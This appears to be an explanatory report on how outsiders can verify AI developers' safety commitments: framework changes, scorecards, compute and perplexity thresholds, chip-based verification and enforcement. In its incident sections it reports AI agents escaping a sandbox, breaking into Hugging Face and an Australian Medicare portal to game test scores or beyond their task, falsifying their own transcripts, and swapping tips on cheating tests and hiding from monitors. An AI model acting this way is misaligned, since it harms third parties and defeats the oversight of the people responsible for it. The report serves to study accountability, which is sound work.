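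Smaller edits can matter too. In version 3.0, a model crossed the research threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Outsiders could at least try to estimate that baseline from public models. By July, the baseline was partly the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without help from AI, which outsiders cannot observe.

### Changes at other developers

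OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Under the new version, it might release even a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would first check that such a change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Experts were divided, and some praised the company for publishing the update.

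The same update made OpenAI's safeguards easier to check in one way. OpenAI had focused on reports about whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it added separate reports on how it designs safeguards and verifies that they work. Judging whether the framework improved overall therefore requires weighing this stronger promise about evidence against the weaker promise about release.

A change at xAI is harder to defend. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that xAI removed the specific capability thresholds in its draft framework from the final version, published in August 2025. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft thresholds. If xAI had adopted the draft, it would have had to explain what it was doing about a model that already exceeded them. This does not prove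 that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4.

Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, as OpenAI does in its release clause. They warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. Each company can use the previous release to excuse its own, so a threshold could become meaningless even if no company decided to abandon it. They also point out that when a company revises its policy without giving reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat.

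Some revisions have gone the other way. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It also said it had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Outsiders can see that OpenAI has not released the model, but they cannot verify the reason.

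### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the research group SaferAI, also scored all twelve published frameworks. They used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who makes the decisions. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total. One criterion is whether the framework states the most risk the company will accept in each field, such as an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks.

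A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% for a partial treatment, 50% for a moderate one and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the first round of scoring and two others checked it. They published a quotation and an explanation for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check the basis for any score they dispute.

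| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that copied the best existing framework on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The second column matters most for conditional commitments because it covers the thresholds and their safeguards. Even a company that copied the best practices would score only 39% in that column. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words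 such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

The exact ranking means much less. If all the criteria had equal weight, raising three of them from 25% to 50% would add about 1.2 points to a company's score, which is more than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Rankings also depend on what the raters assess. Meta came out slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here, but another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also considered things like safety research. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

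A high score would not show that a company follows its framework or that its thresholds are sensible. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could earn points for defining a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. A company with good private practices but a short public document would score badly. Anthropic's score is for its policy before the February 2026 rewrite. The rewrite replaced firm promises with goals, which would probably lower the score, though its new provisions for outside review might earn back some points.

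Stelling and colleagues also briefly address whether companies kept their promises. They name six companies that had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a framework but had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. They report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally describes a model's test results, although xAI had committed to sharing those results.

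These are all failures to publish something, which is the easiest kind of breach for outsiders to detect. If a company skipped an internal security audit, no missing web page would reveal it. A compliance score based on public evidence would therefore mostly measure how well companies keep their promises to publish, and they could be keeping their security promises much better or worse.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face break-in

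Incidents can reveal failures that no company would choose to publish, though usually after the damage is done. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began with a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant each of its agents to work alone and without internet access, but the agents left notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages, then used that server to reach the internet.

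Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agents went to Hugging Face looking for ways to get a passing score.

OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 that makes it possible to work out roughly who knew what at each stage:

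| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training used a flaw in the server to reach the internet | Around this time, one team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Monitoring detected agents scanning the research network | Responders found the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
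| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the server | OpenAI fixed the known flaws, but response leaders did not grasp the importance of the message board |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI's monitoring did not alert it to the break-in |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
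| July 19 to 21 | An alert led OpenAI to investigate | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on July 20 and told the public on July 21 |

OpenAI disclosed the break-in quickly once it had made the connection. It was slower to respond to the warning signs, which a team had seen more than six weeks before the break-in and responders had seen again two weeks before it. Different people had parts of the evidence, but those who could have stopped the tests did not connect them. OpenAI acknowledged that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

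### What the outside investigation added

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, because they wrongly believed it would check whether they had found their answers in the intended way.

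The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. METR found that they succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. This is a problem for any investigation that relies on such records, and a good reason for companies to keep logs where the agents can't change them.

METR's findings are good evidence of what the agents did, but they don't independently confirm what OpenAI's staff knew. The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation process, so the dates in the table come mainly from the company's account. The investigators also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they considered often unreliable.

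METR also wrote that it was aware its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, though it stood by its conclusions. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, who wanted dozens of investigators with no relationship to the company, given as much time as they needed.

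### Which promises the break-in tested

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which applied here, OpenAI promised to halt development if a model reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Several experts argued that the break-in showed a model at that level. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the model looked "awfully like" one that met the criteria (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this.

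The wording leaves room for disagreement. One part of the definition requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading put the model over the threshold, but noted that this phrase might require more serious flaws than the agents had used. The agents also got some of their access from passwords and keys that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, which is little evidence that they could defeat strong defences.

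The definition also concerns what "a model" can do, whereas hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries in this attack. METR found that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone. If the threshold applies to a single agent, the research model might fall below it. But a person who stole the model could also run hundreds of copies, so the group's ability seems the better measure of the danger.

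OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Astra, for which the company could not rule out the Critical level, had not taken part in the break-in. OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had placed at that level, which implies that it had not placed the research model involved in the break-in there. It is hard to see how OpenAI could have confidently ruled out the Critical level for a model that had just helped break into a real company. OpenAI had promised in July to take the incident to its safety committees under the framework. A published explanation of why the research model fell short of Critical would have helped outsiders understand where the threshold lies.

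OpenAI may have carried out much of the response anyway. It stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25 and locked away its weights. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said in August that it had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on hold. So OpenAI took steps that the framework might have required without saying that the trigger had occurred, which people who judge compliance only by official ratings would miss.

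The incident is stronger evidence about a promise that applies at a lower risk level. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, as "High" for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework calls for protection against a model that behaves deceptively or works against its developer's intentions during large-scale internal use. The Midas Project had complained in February that OpenAI lacked this protection for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the protection was required only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could do.

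That reply would be much less convincing for agents that worked independently for days. OpenAI could still argue that a test is not "internal use", but it had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the danger did not depend on what the company called the activity. OpenAI argues in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe, but it had left them off during the tests to measure the models' full ability. As with Anthropic's contractor platforms, the existing safeguards did not cover the activity that needed them.

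### The Medicare portal

On June 19, three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, another OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent found a way to make the site run its commands without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

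Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI notified the agency responsible for Medicare on September 10, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff first read the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

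OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach for up to 54 of the 83 days before it sent the email. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling the agency, a delay that it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Better monitoring might have shortened the first delay. The second resulted from a choice about disclosure, and a company could shorten such a delay by giving a preliminary warning before it finishes investigating.

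The government's own systems had not detected the breach either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why. The public learned of the incident only because OpenAI searched its own records and reported what it found.

The breach is weaker evidence about the Critical threshold than the Hugging Face attack, since a single statistics portal may not have been well protected. It is more relevant to the promise to guard against misbehaviour in internal use. The agent lacked the safeguards a public model usually has, and nobody stopped it when it went beyond its task. If OpenAI had noticed the breach in June, it would have had a clear warning before its agents reached Hugging Face.

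A clean public record is therefore weak evidence that a developer has had no incidents. Suppose each incident independently has a 30% chance of becoming public within a few months. If a developer had ten incidents, there would be a 97% chance of at least one becoming public, but a developer with only one would still look clean 70% of the time. A clean record can therefore be good evidence against a long series of failures, but it doesn't rule out a single serious one.

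Comparing developers by number of known incidents is also unfair to those that look hardest for them. OpenAI had disclosed six other cases of misbehaviour in the week before the Medicare news. Anthropic reported that its models had also broken into real systems during tests, but only after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. A company that never reviewed its old records could easily have fewer known incidents than either.

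### What insiders can add

Employees sometimes know about incidents that their company has not disclosed. OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a mostly inactive German programming wiki, and used it for about two months to swap advice on cheating on tests and hiding from human monitors. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, according to Nolan. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not fully address an accusation about executives.

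The employees' account is more credible because outsiders could check part of it. Anyone can see a public wiki's editing history, and the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The activity stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to the company visited the site, which suggests that someone at OpenAI had found out. This supports the claim that staff knew, but it can't show whether executives told them to stay silent.

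After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. The public later learned about the wiki from journalists, who had help from employees who were not authorized to talk.

Anonymous sources can be accurate and still leave out a lot. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that, according to people familiar with the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI did not notice the hacking until well after the threat was contained. The dates in OpenAI's technical report agree with this. But the report also describes the sightings in May and June, which matter more for judging whether the company could have prevented the attack. Someone who knew only about the July investigation could have told the truth and still given too favorable an impression of OpenAI.

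The chance that someone speaks up depends partly on how many people know. If each person has a 1% chance of going public and they decide independently, the chance that at least one will is 87% among 200 people but only 5% among five. Anthropic's rule that at least 200 employees receive the full risk report could therefore help outsiders as well as staff. By this reasoning, someone was less likely to speak up about OpenAI's research model, because only a small number of employees used it.

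The 87% is probably too high for a real company, because employees don't decide independently. They face the same confidentiality agreements and risk of losing their jobs, and many own shares that would fall in value after a scandal. Legal protection can reduce some of these risks, but it can't make colleagues welcome someone who has damaged the company. A lack of whistleblowers may therefore mean that nothing is wrong, or that everyone who knew of a problem decided that reporting it was too risky.

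Insiders can also be wrong, or have a grudge. Their claims are easiest to check when they concern an event, such as a break-in or a filter that someone switched off, because there should be records of it. A claim that a model has crossed a vaguely worded threshold is harder to prove, because colleagues with the same test results may honestly disagree. A developer could make such claims more useful by letting employees file dated objections with an outside reviewer, who could publish the number of objections and the thresholds they concerned without naming anyone.

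## Compute counts, other proxies and technical proof

A count leaves much less room for disagreement than words such as "significant" or "dramatic", so lawmakers and some developers have looked for a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the danger. The most common proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

### Estimating training compute

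Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how many operations it will need, so a compute threshold can apply before there is a model to test. The model also can't lower the count by underperforming on tests.

Outsiders can estimate the count in two ways. The first uses the model's size and the amount of text it learned from:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

There are two ways to estimate training compute. The first multiplies the number of tokens by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that the model uses for each token, and then by about six. Training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction for each token and four more to work out how to improve it. The second way multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run.

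Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), guessed that one of Anthropic's Opus 4 models had about 450 billion active parameters and was trained on 27 trillion tokens, or 60 per active parameter. The first formula gives 7.3 × 10^25 operations. Nesov also guessed that the training used the equivalent of about 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip ran at 40% of its peak of about 10^15 operations per second, the run would take 84 days.

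Nesov previously assumed a larger model and twice as many tokens per parameter, which gives 3 × 10^26 operations. He cut the estimate by about three quarters after Anthropic disclosed information about its training. A well-informed outsider can therefore put a model on the wrong side of a 10^26 threshold.

Even an exact count depends on the type of arithmetic. Many chips do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so two runs that use the same chips for the same time could have counts that differ by a factor of about two.

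### Which models fall below the thresholds

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes by the developer. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

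The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Above it, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", though the developer can argue otherwise. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The act's recitals include the compute used to produce synthetic training data in the total, but California's definition does not mention it, so the same model could have a higher count in Europe.

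On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some with far fewer. The models below 10^26 included some that had advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

According to backslashN, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. If so, these models fall below California's threshold even though the law counts that stage. But outsiders cannot tell from "most" which models these are. Nesov thought Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, might still be above 10^26. A company that has trained one model above the threshold is still a frontier developer under the California law, although duties specific to a frontier model would not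 cover its smaller ones. It is unclear whether the smaller models exceed Europe's threshold, because "fewer than 10^26" could mean 9 × 10^25 or 9 × 10^24.

The disclosure shows that 10^26 is a poor trigger for dangerous capability. Anthropic called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish thought the lower threshold might bring in more Anthropic models than models from other companies, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

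A lower threshold would also go out of date. Epoch AI's *capabilities index* explains that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. In the example in Anthropic's policy, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in about two years.

A compute threshold still works fairly well as a first filter for choosing which companies to examine. McCandlish and his colleague Jared Kaplan both say compute remains important for AI research, since companies need it for experiments and producing data as well as the final training run. A regulator could therefore count a company's total research compute, which would be harder to keep low than the size of any one run. The regulator would still need another kind of evidence to decide which models are dangerous.

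### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a proxy that does reflect improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends measuring how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and basing shared limits partly on the result. The test takes place after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text.

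Suppose a short piece of text has four tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. The log-perplexity, or loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

(0.22 + 0.69 + 0.69 + 1.61) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.80

The perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens each time. If a better model gives the last token a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the loss falls to 0.63 and the perplexity to 1.9.

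On a set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He therefore wants developers to agree on limits and cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

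Unlike most capability tests, this measure does not require anyone to guess in advance which dangerous ability will appear, and it does not saturate as quickly as a benchmark.

But developers might soon reach the limit of 0.70. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. 机器之心 reported that OpenAI's unreleased November model had reached 0.732. From there, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent rate, or in nearly a year and a half at the old rate. A shared limit at 0.70 would therefore need to come into force before most people had agreed on how to measure it.

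Comparing losses between companies is harder than tracking one company's losses over time, because companies use different test texts and split words into tokens differently. If one model treats a word as a single token and another splits it into two, the second can have half the loss per token while predicting the word equally well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, who suggests measuring loss per byte of text instead. Microsoft had already shown that a direct comparison is possible by running its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test set with the same tokenizer. It reported a loss of 0.819.

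### Anthropic's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded by publishing the company's loss figures. He was eager to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought it had three drawbacks as a limit.

Loss misses improvements from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists the figures that Kaplan used to make this point. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

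| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A limit needs an upper bound, because it is meant to guarantee that a model is not too capable.

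Kaplan's next objection was that a developer could easily make its loss look worse. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the model near the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A developer could change how it does this, or use a different training objective, and still get an equally good model after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the company would give up almost nothing. By contrast, it could get a worse score on a general capability index only by selling a worse product or lying.

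He also worried that a limit on pretraining would push companies to use smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. A mistake in one of the thousands of reward environments could then teach a model to chase scores in harmful ways. In Anthropic's automated tests, misaligned behavior fell as models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, since it covers only four models and Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested. Kaplan acknowledged this problem and also conceded that stronger base models may do more reasoning without writing it down.

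Pachocki had already partly answered the first objection. He wrote that loss does not capture gains from written reasoning, and he proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". A rule could require a developer to stop when either its model's loss or its capability score crossed a limit, which would have caught both GPT-4.5 and o3. The objection about manipulation seems harder to answer. A reviewer with access to the training records could look for unusual choices late in pretraining, but many of those choices would also have innocent explanations.

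Kaplan proposed combining loss with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the results on unreleased models. He also supported a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to develop its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't check when this waiting period starts or whether Anthropic follows it. Research on alignment and security is exempt, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. The company's computers should have records of when a training run ended and what they ran next, but it's unclear whether an outsider could trust those records.

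### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could check each other's AI programs without relying on each other's claims. Its approach starts with finding the chips, because records from one data center are of little use if the owner can train the model somewhere else.

The low-tech way is to send inspectors, who would count the chips in each declared data center, compare the total with the manufacturers' records, and install cameras to make sure no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could start immediately if the host allowed inspectors in.

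Chips could also help verify their location. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. Replies to several servers narrow down the area. The owner doesn't have to admit inspectors or reveal the chip's exact location.

This works only if nobody can extract the key. Otherwise the owner could put the key in another device and leave that device at the declared site while the real chip runs elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart expected reliable location reports to need better protection against tampering.

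Both methods also need an accurate initial count and a way to stop smuggling. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centers. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, whereas a developer can spread a training run across many ordinary-looking buildings.

### Accounting for what the chips did

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can try to show that nobody used them for a large training run. The data center keeps a record of its work, and the inspectors check whether the unexplained time would be enough for a violation.

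A data center with 50,000 chips has 108 million chip-hours available over 90 days, enough for about 1.6 × 10^26 operations at the speed assumed earlier. A run of 10^26 operations would need about 69 million chip-hours, so to rule one out, the operator has to account for at least 39 million, or 36% of the total. If the limit is 10^25, a run would need only about 7 million chip-hours, and the operator has to account for 94%. The lower threshold that Anthropic recommends for regulation would therefore be much harder to verify this way.

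The verifier has to add up the unexplained time across sites. Suppose 5% of the time at each of ten such data centers is unexplained. No single site could have done a run of 10^25 operations in that time, but together they could have done nearly 8 × 10^25.

The register also has to be true. One way to test it combines cryptographic commitments with re-running a sample:

1. While a job runs, the data center saves copies of its state and computes a hash of each, a short string that acts as a fingerprint. It gives the hashes to the verifier but keeps the copies.
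2. The verifier later picks some sections of the work at random.
3. The data center provides the saved files for those sections. If it has changed them, the hashes no longer match.
4. A computer that both sides trust repeats the work and compares the results.

If 10% of the sections are false, checking 29 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are false, the verifier needs to check 299 for the same chance. Honest runs can also give slightly different results because chips may round numbers differently or add them in a different order, so the verifier has to allow small differences without accepting a fake.

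Scher and Thiergart call a data center that both sides trust "a tall order". The owner would have to believe that the data center won't leak valuable code, and the verifier would have to believe that the owner hasn't tampered with it.

Another method limits what the chips can do, so it needs no access to the code. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones between groups. Answering users takes very little communication, since text is small. Training across many groups takes much more, because the groups must share updates for the whole model. For a model with 450 billion parameters at two bytes each, one uncompressed update is 900 gigabytes, which would take more than ten days to send at one megabyte per second.

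Scher and Thiergart thought this would require only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access and monitoring. But developers could compress the updates or exchange them less often. The method may also be weaker against reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does for customers. Kaplan's figures show how much capability a developer can gain from reinforcement learning.

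A more ambitious idea is to add a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips the AI chip connects to. An enclosure could destroy the chip if somebody tried to open the enclosure. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. They had no working example at scale to cite, and warned that most verification methods needed years of research.

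All of these methods get harder as training becomes more efficient. Nesov's estimated Opus run would take about 14 months on 5,000 chips, but less than five months if algorithms became three times as efficient. A verifier would then have to watch much smaller data centers, including some that currently look harmless. backslashN feared that Anthropic's disclosure was bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, which may still be well above 10^26 operations.

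### Proving which model took the test

If a developer reports that its model failed a weapons test, an outsider might wonder whether the developer tested a weaker model or never ran the test. Hardware can provide evidence on both questions through a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps its contents secret and can report what it is running.

The developer computes a hash of the model's weights and gives it to the verifier. Both sides approve the test program, and the protected hardware loads the program and the model. The hardware prevents the developer from reading secret test questions and the verifier from copying the weights. It then signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model and the test. The servers that answer customers can produce a similar statement, and if the model hashes match, the developer has deployed the model it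 tested.

Nvidia already sells AI chips with a feature of this kind, called Confidential Computing. Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions of the technique to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. The proof also holds only if the manufacturer protected the signing keys and the approved program has no hidden flaws.

Even if the weights match, the customers' version could have different instructions, tools or filters, so the hashes need to cover those too. Retraining changes the hash even if it hardly affects the model, so a developer that updates an internal model daily would need a new proof every day. A developer could also run a test 20 times and report only the lowest score. To prevent this, the hardware would have to number every run, and the verifier would have to ask about any gaps in the reported numbers.

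Even perfect proof that a test took place does not show that the test was any good. If a model failed ten attempts because the token limit was too low, or because it recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, the hardware would correctly certify ten failures. A signature on METR's data for GPT-5.6 Sol would not have settled how to treat the cheating. Technical proof is therefore much more useful for checking whether a developer reported its results honestly than for deciding whether its model is dangerous.

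### Commitments that depend on what competitors do

Some commitments depend on events inside another organisation, which are even harder to observe. One is Anthropic's promise to delay development if it has clear evidence of a lead over its competitors. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believed it had a significant lead. Anthropic also makes commitments for cases where it can be confident that competitors are following strong safety standards. It warns that it often won't have enough information to tell whether these conditions hold.

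The data Kaplan published show why. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on its capability index, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. But OpenAI also had a stronger unreleased model, for which Anthropic had no score. If that model was 6.9 points ahead of OpenAI's best released one, as Anthropic's internal model was of its own, Anthropic's lead would be only about 3 points instead of 9.9. Anthropic had also tested its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's in their public one.

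Because the commitment to delay requires clear evidence of a lead, Anthropic can usually carry on when the evidence is uncertain. If it instead had to delay unless there was evidence of a close competitor, it would have a reason to find out whether one existed. Companies could help each other find out by running their unreleased models on a shared test set, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's. Comparing models this way might be a better use of loss than setting a hard limit on it, especially alongside a capability score. But a company that wanted its competitors to pause would then have a reason to hide its progress.

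A promise that applies only if every competitor joins is even easier to avoid. Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's earlier slowdown pledge as one that "never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. If each of five competitors independently had an 80% chance of joining, all five would join only 33% of the time, but at least four would join 74% of the time. A company that wants such a commitment to take effect should therefore name the few competitors that matter most, or accept participation by most of them.

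### Guardrails between the United States and China

The United States and China would face the same problem if they agreed on joint guardrails for AI. Either government might accept a limit only if the other kept to it, and neither could rely on the other's courts or press to reveal a violation. Scher and Thiergart use this case to explain how demanding verification has to be, since a state could use all the resources of its intelligence services to try to fool inspectors.

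How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly a country could train a forbidden model. At the speeds assumed earlier, a run of 7.3 × 10^25 operations takes 84 days on 25,000 chips but only 21 days on 100,000. Inspectors who come every 30 days would catch the slower run before it finished but could miss the faster one. A very large data center would therefore need permanent cameras or secure hardware, while occasional visits might be enough for a small one.

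Export controls make the task easier by limiting the number of countries with enough chips. Interviews and whistleblower protections would also help, and they can address questions that chip-based checks could not answer, such as whether a government has a secret project. Scher and Thiergart were fairly optimistic that inspectors could make up for much of the missing technology if both governments were willing to let them in.

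The agreement should also specify which events would free either side from its obligations. As in a contract, it should be easy to establish whether these events have happened. For example, either side might suspend the limit if the other refuses an inspection or can't account for a certain number of chips.

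## Enforcing a commitment when a breach is hard to prove

A developer that breaks a legally binding commitment can be penalized only if someone can prove the breach. An enforcer could try to prove that the trigger occurred, that the developer did not carry out the promised response, that it skipped a procedure, or that it made a false statement. The later items on this list are usually easier to prove.

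In an ordinary American civil case, the state must show that its claim is more likely true than not. In the earlier worked example, the chance of a crossing was 64% after one positive test, so the state might narrowly win, and 7.7% after one negative test, so it would almost certainly lose. A missing response is easier to prove than a crossing, because filters, access controls and training runs leave records. A skipped procedure can be easier still, since anyone can see that a report did not appear by its deadline. If the claim is that the developer made a false statement, the statement itself is half of the evidence, and the enforcer needs only a record that contradicts it. This works best for statements about events and procedures, because disproving a statement that a model is below a threshold is as hard as measuring the model against that threshold.

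### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. A month later the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against deceptive behavior. Nolan (2026) called the case a possible first test of the law in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

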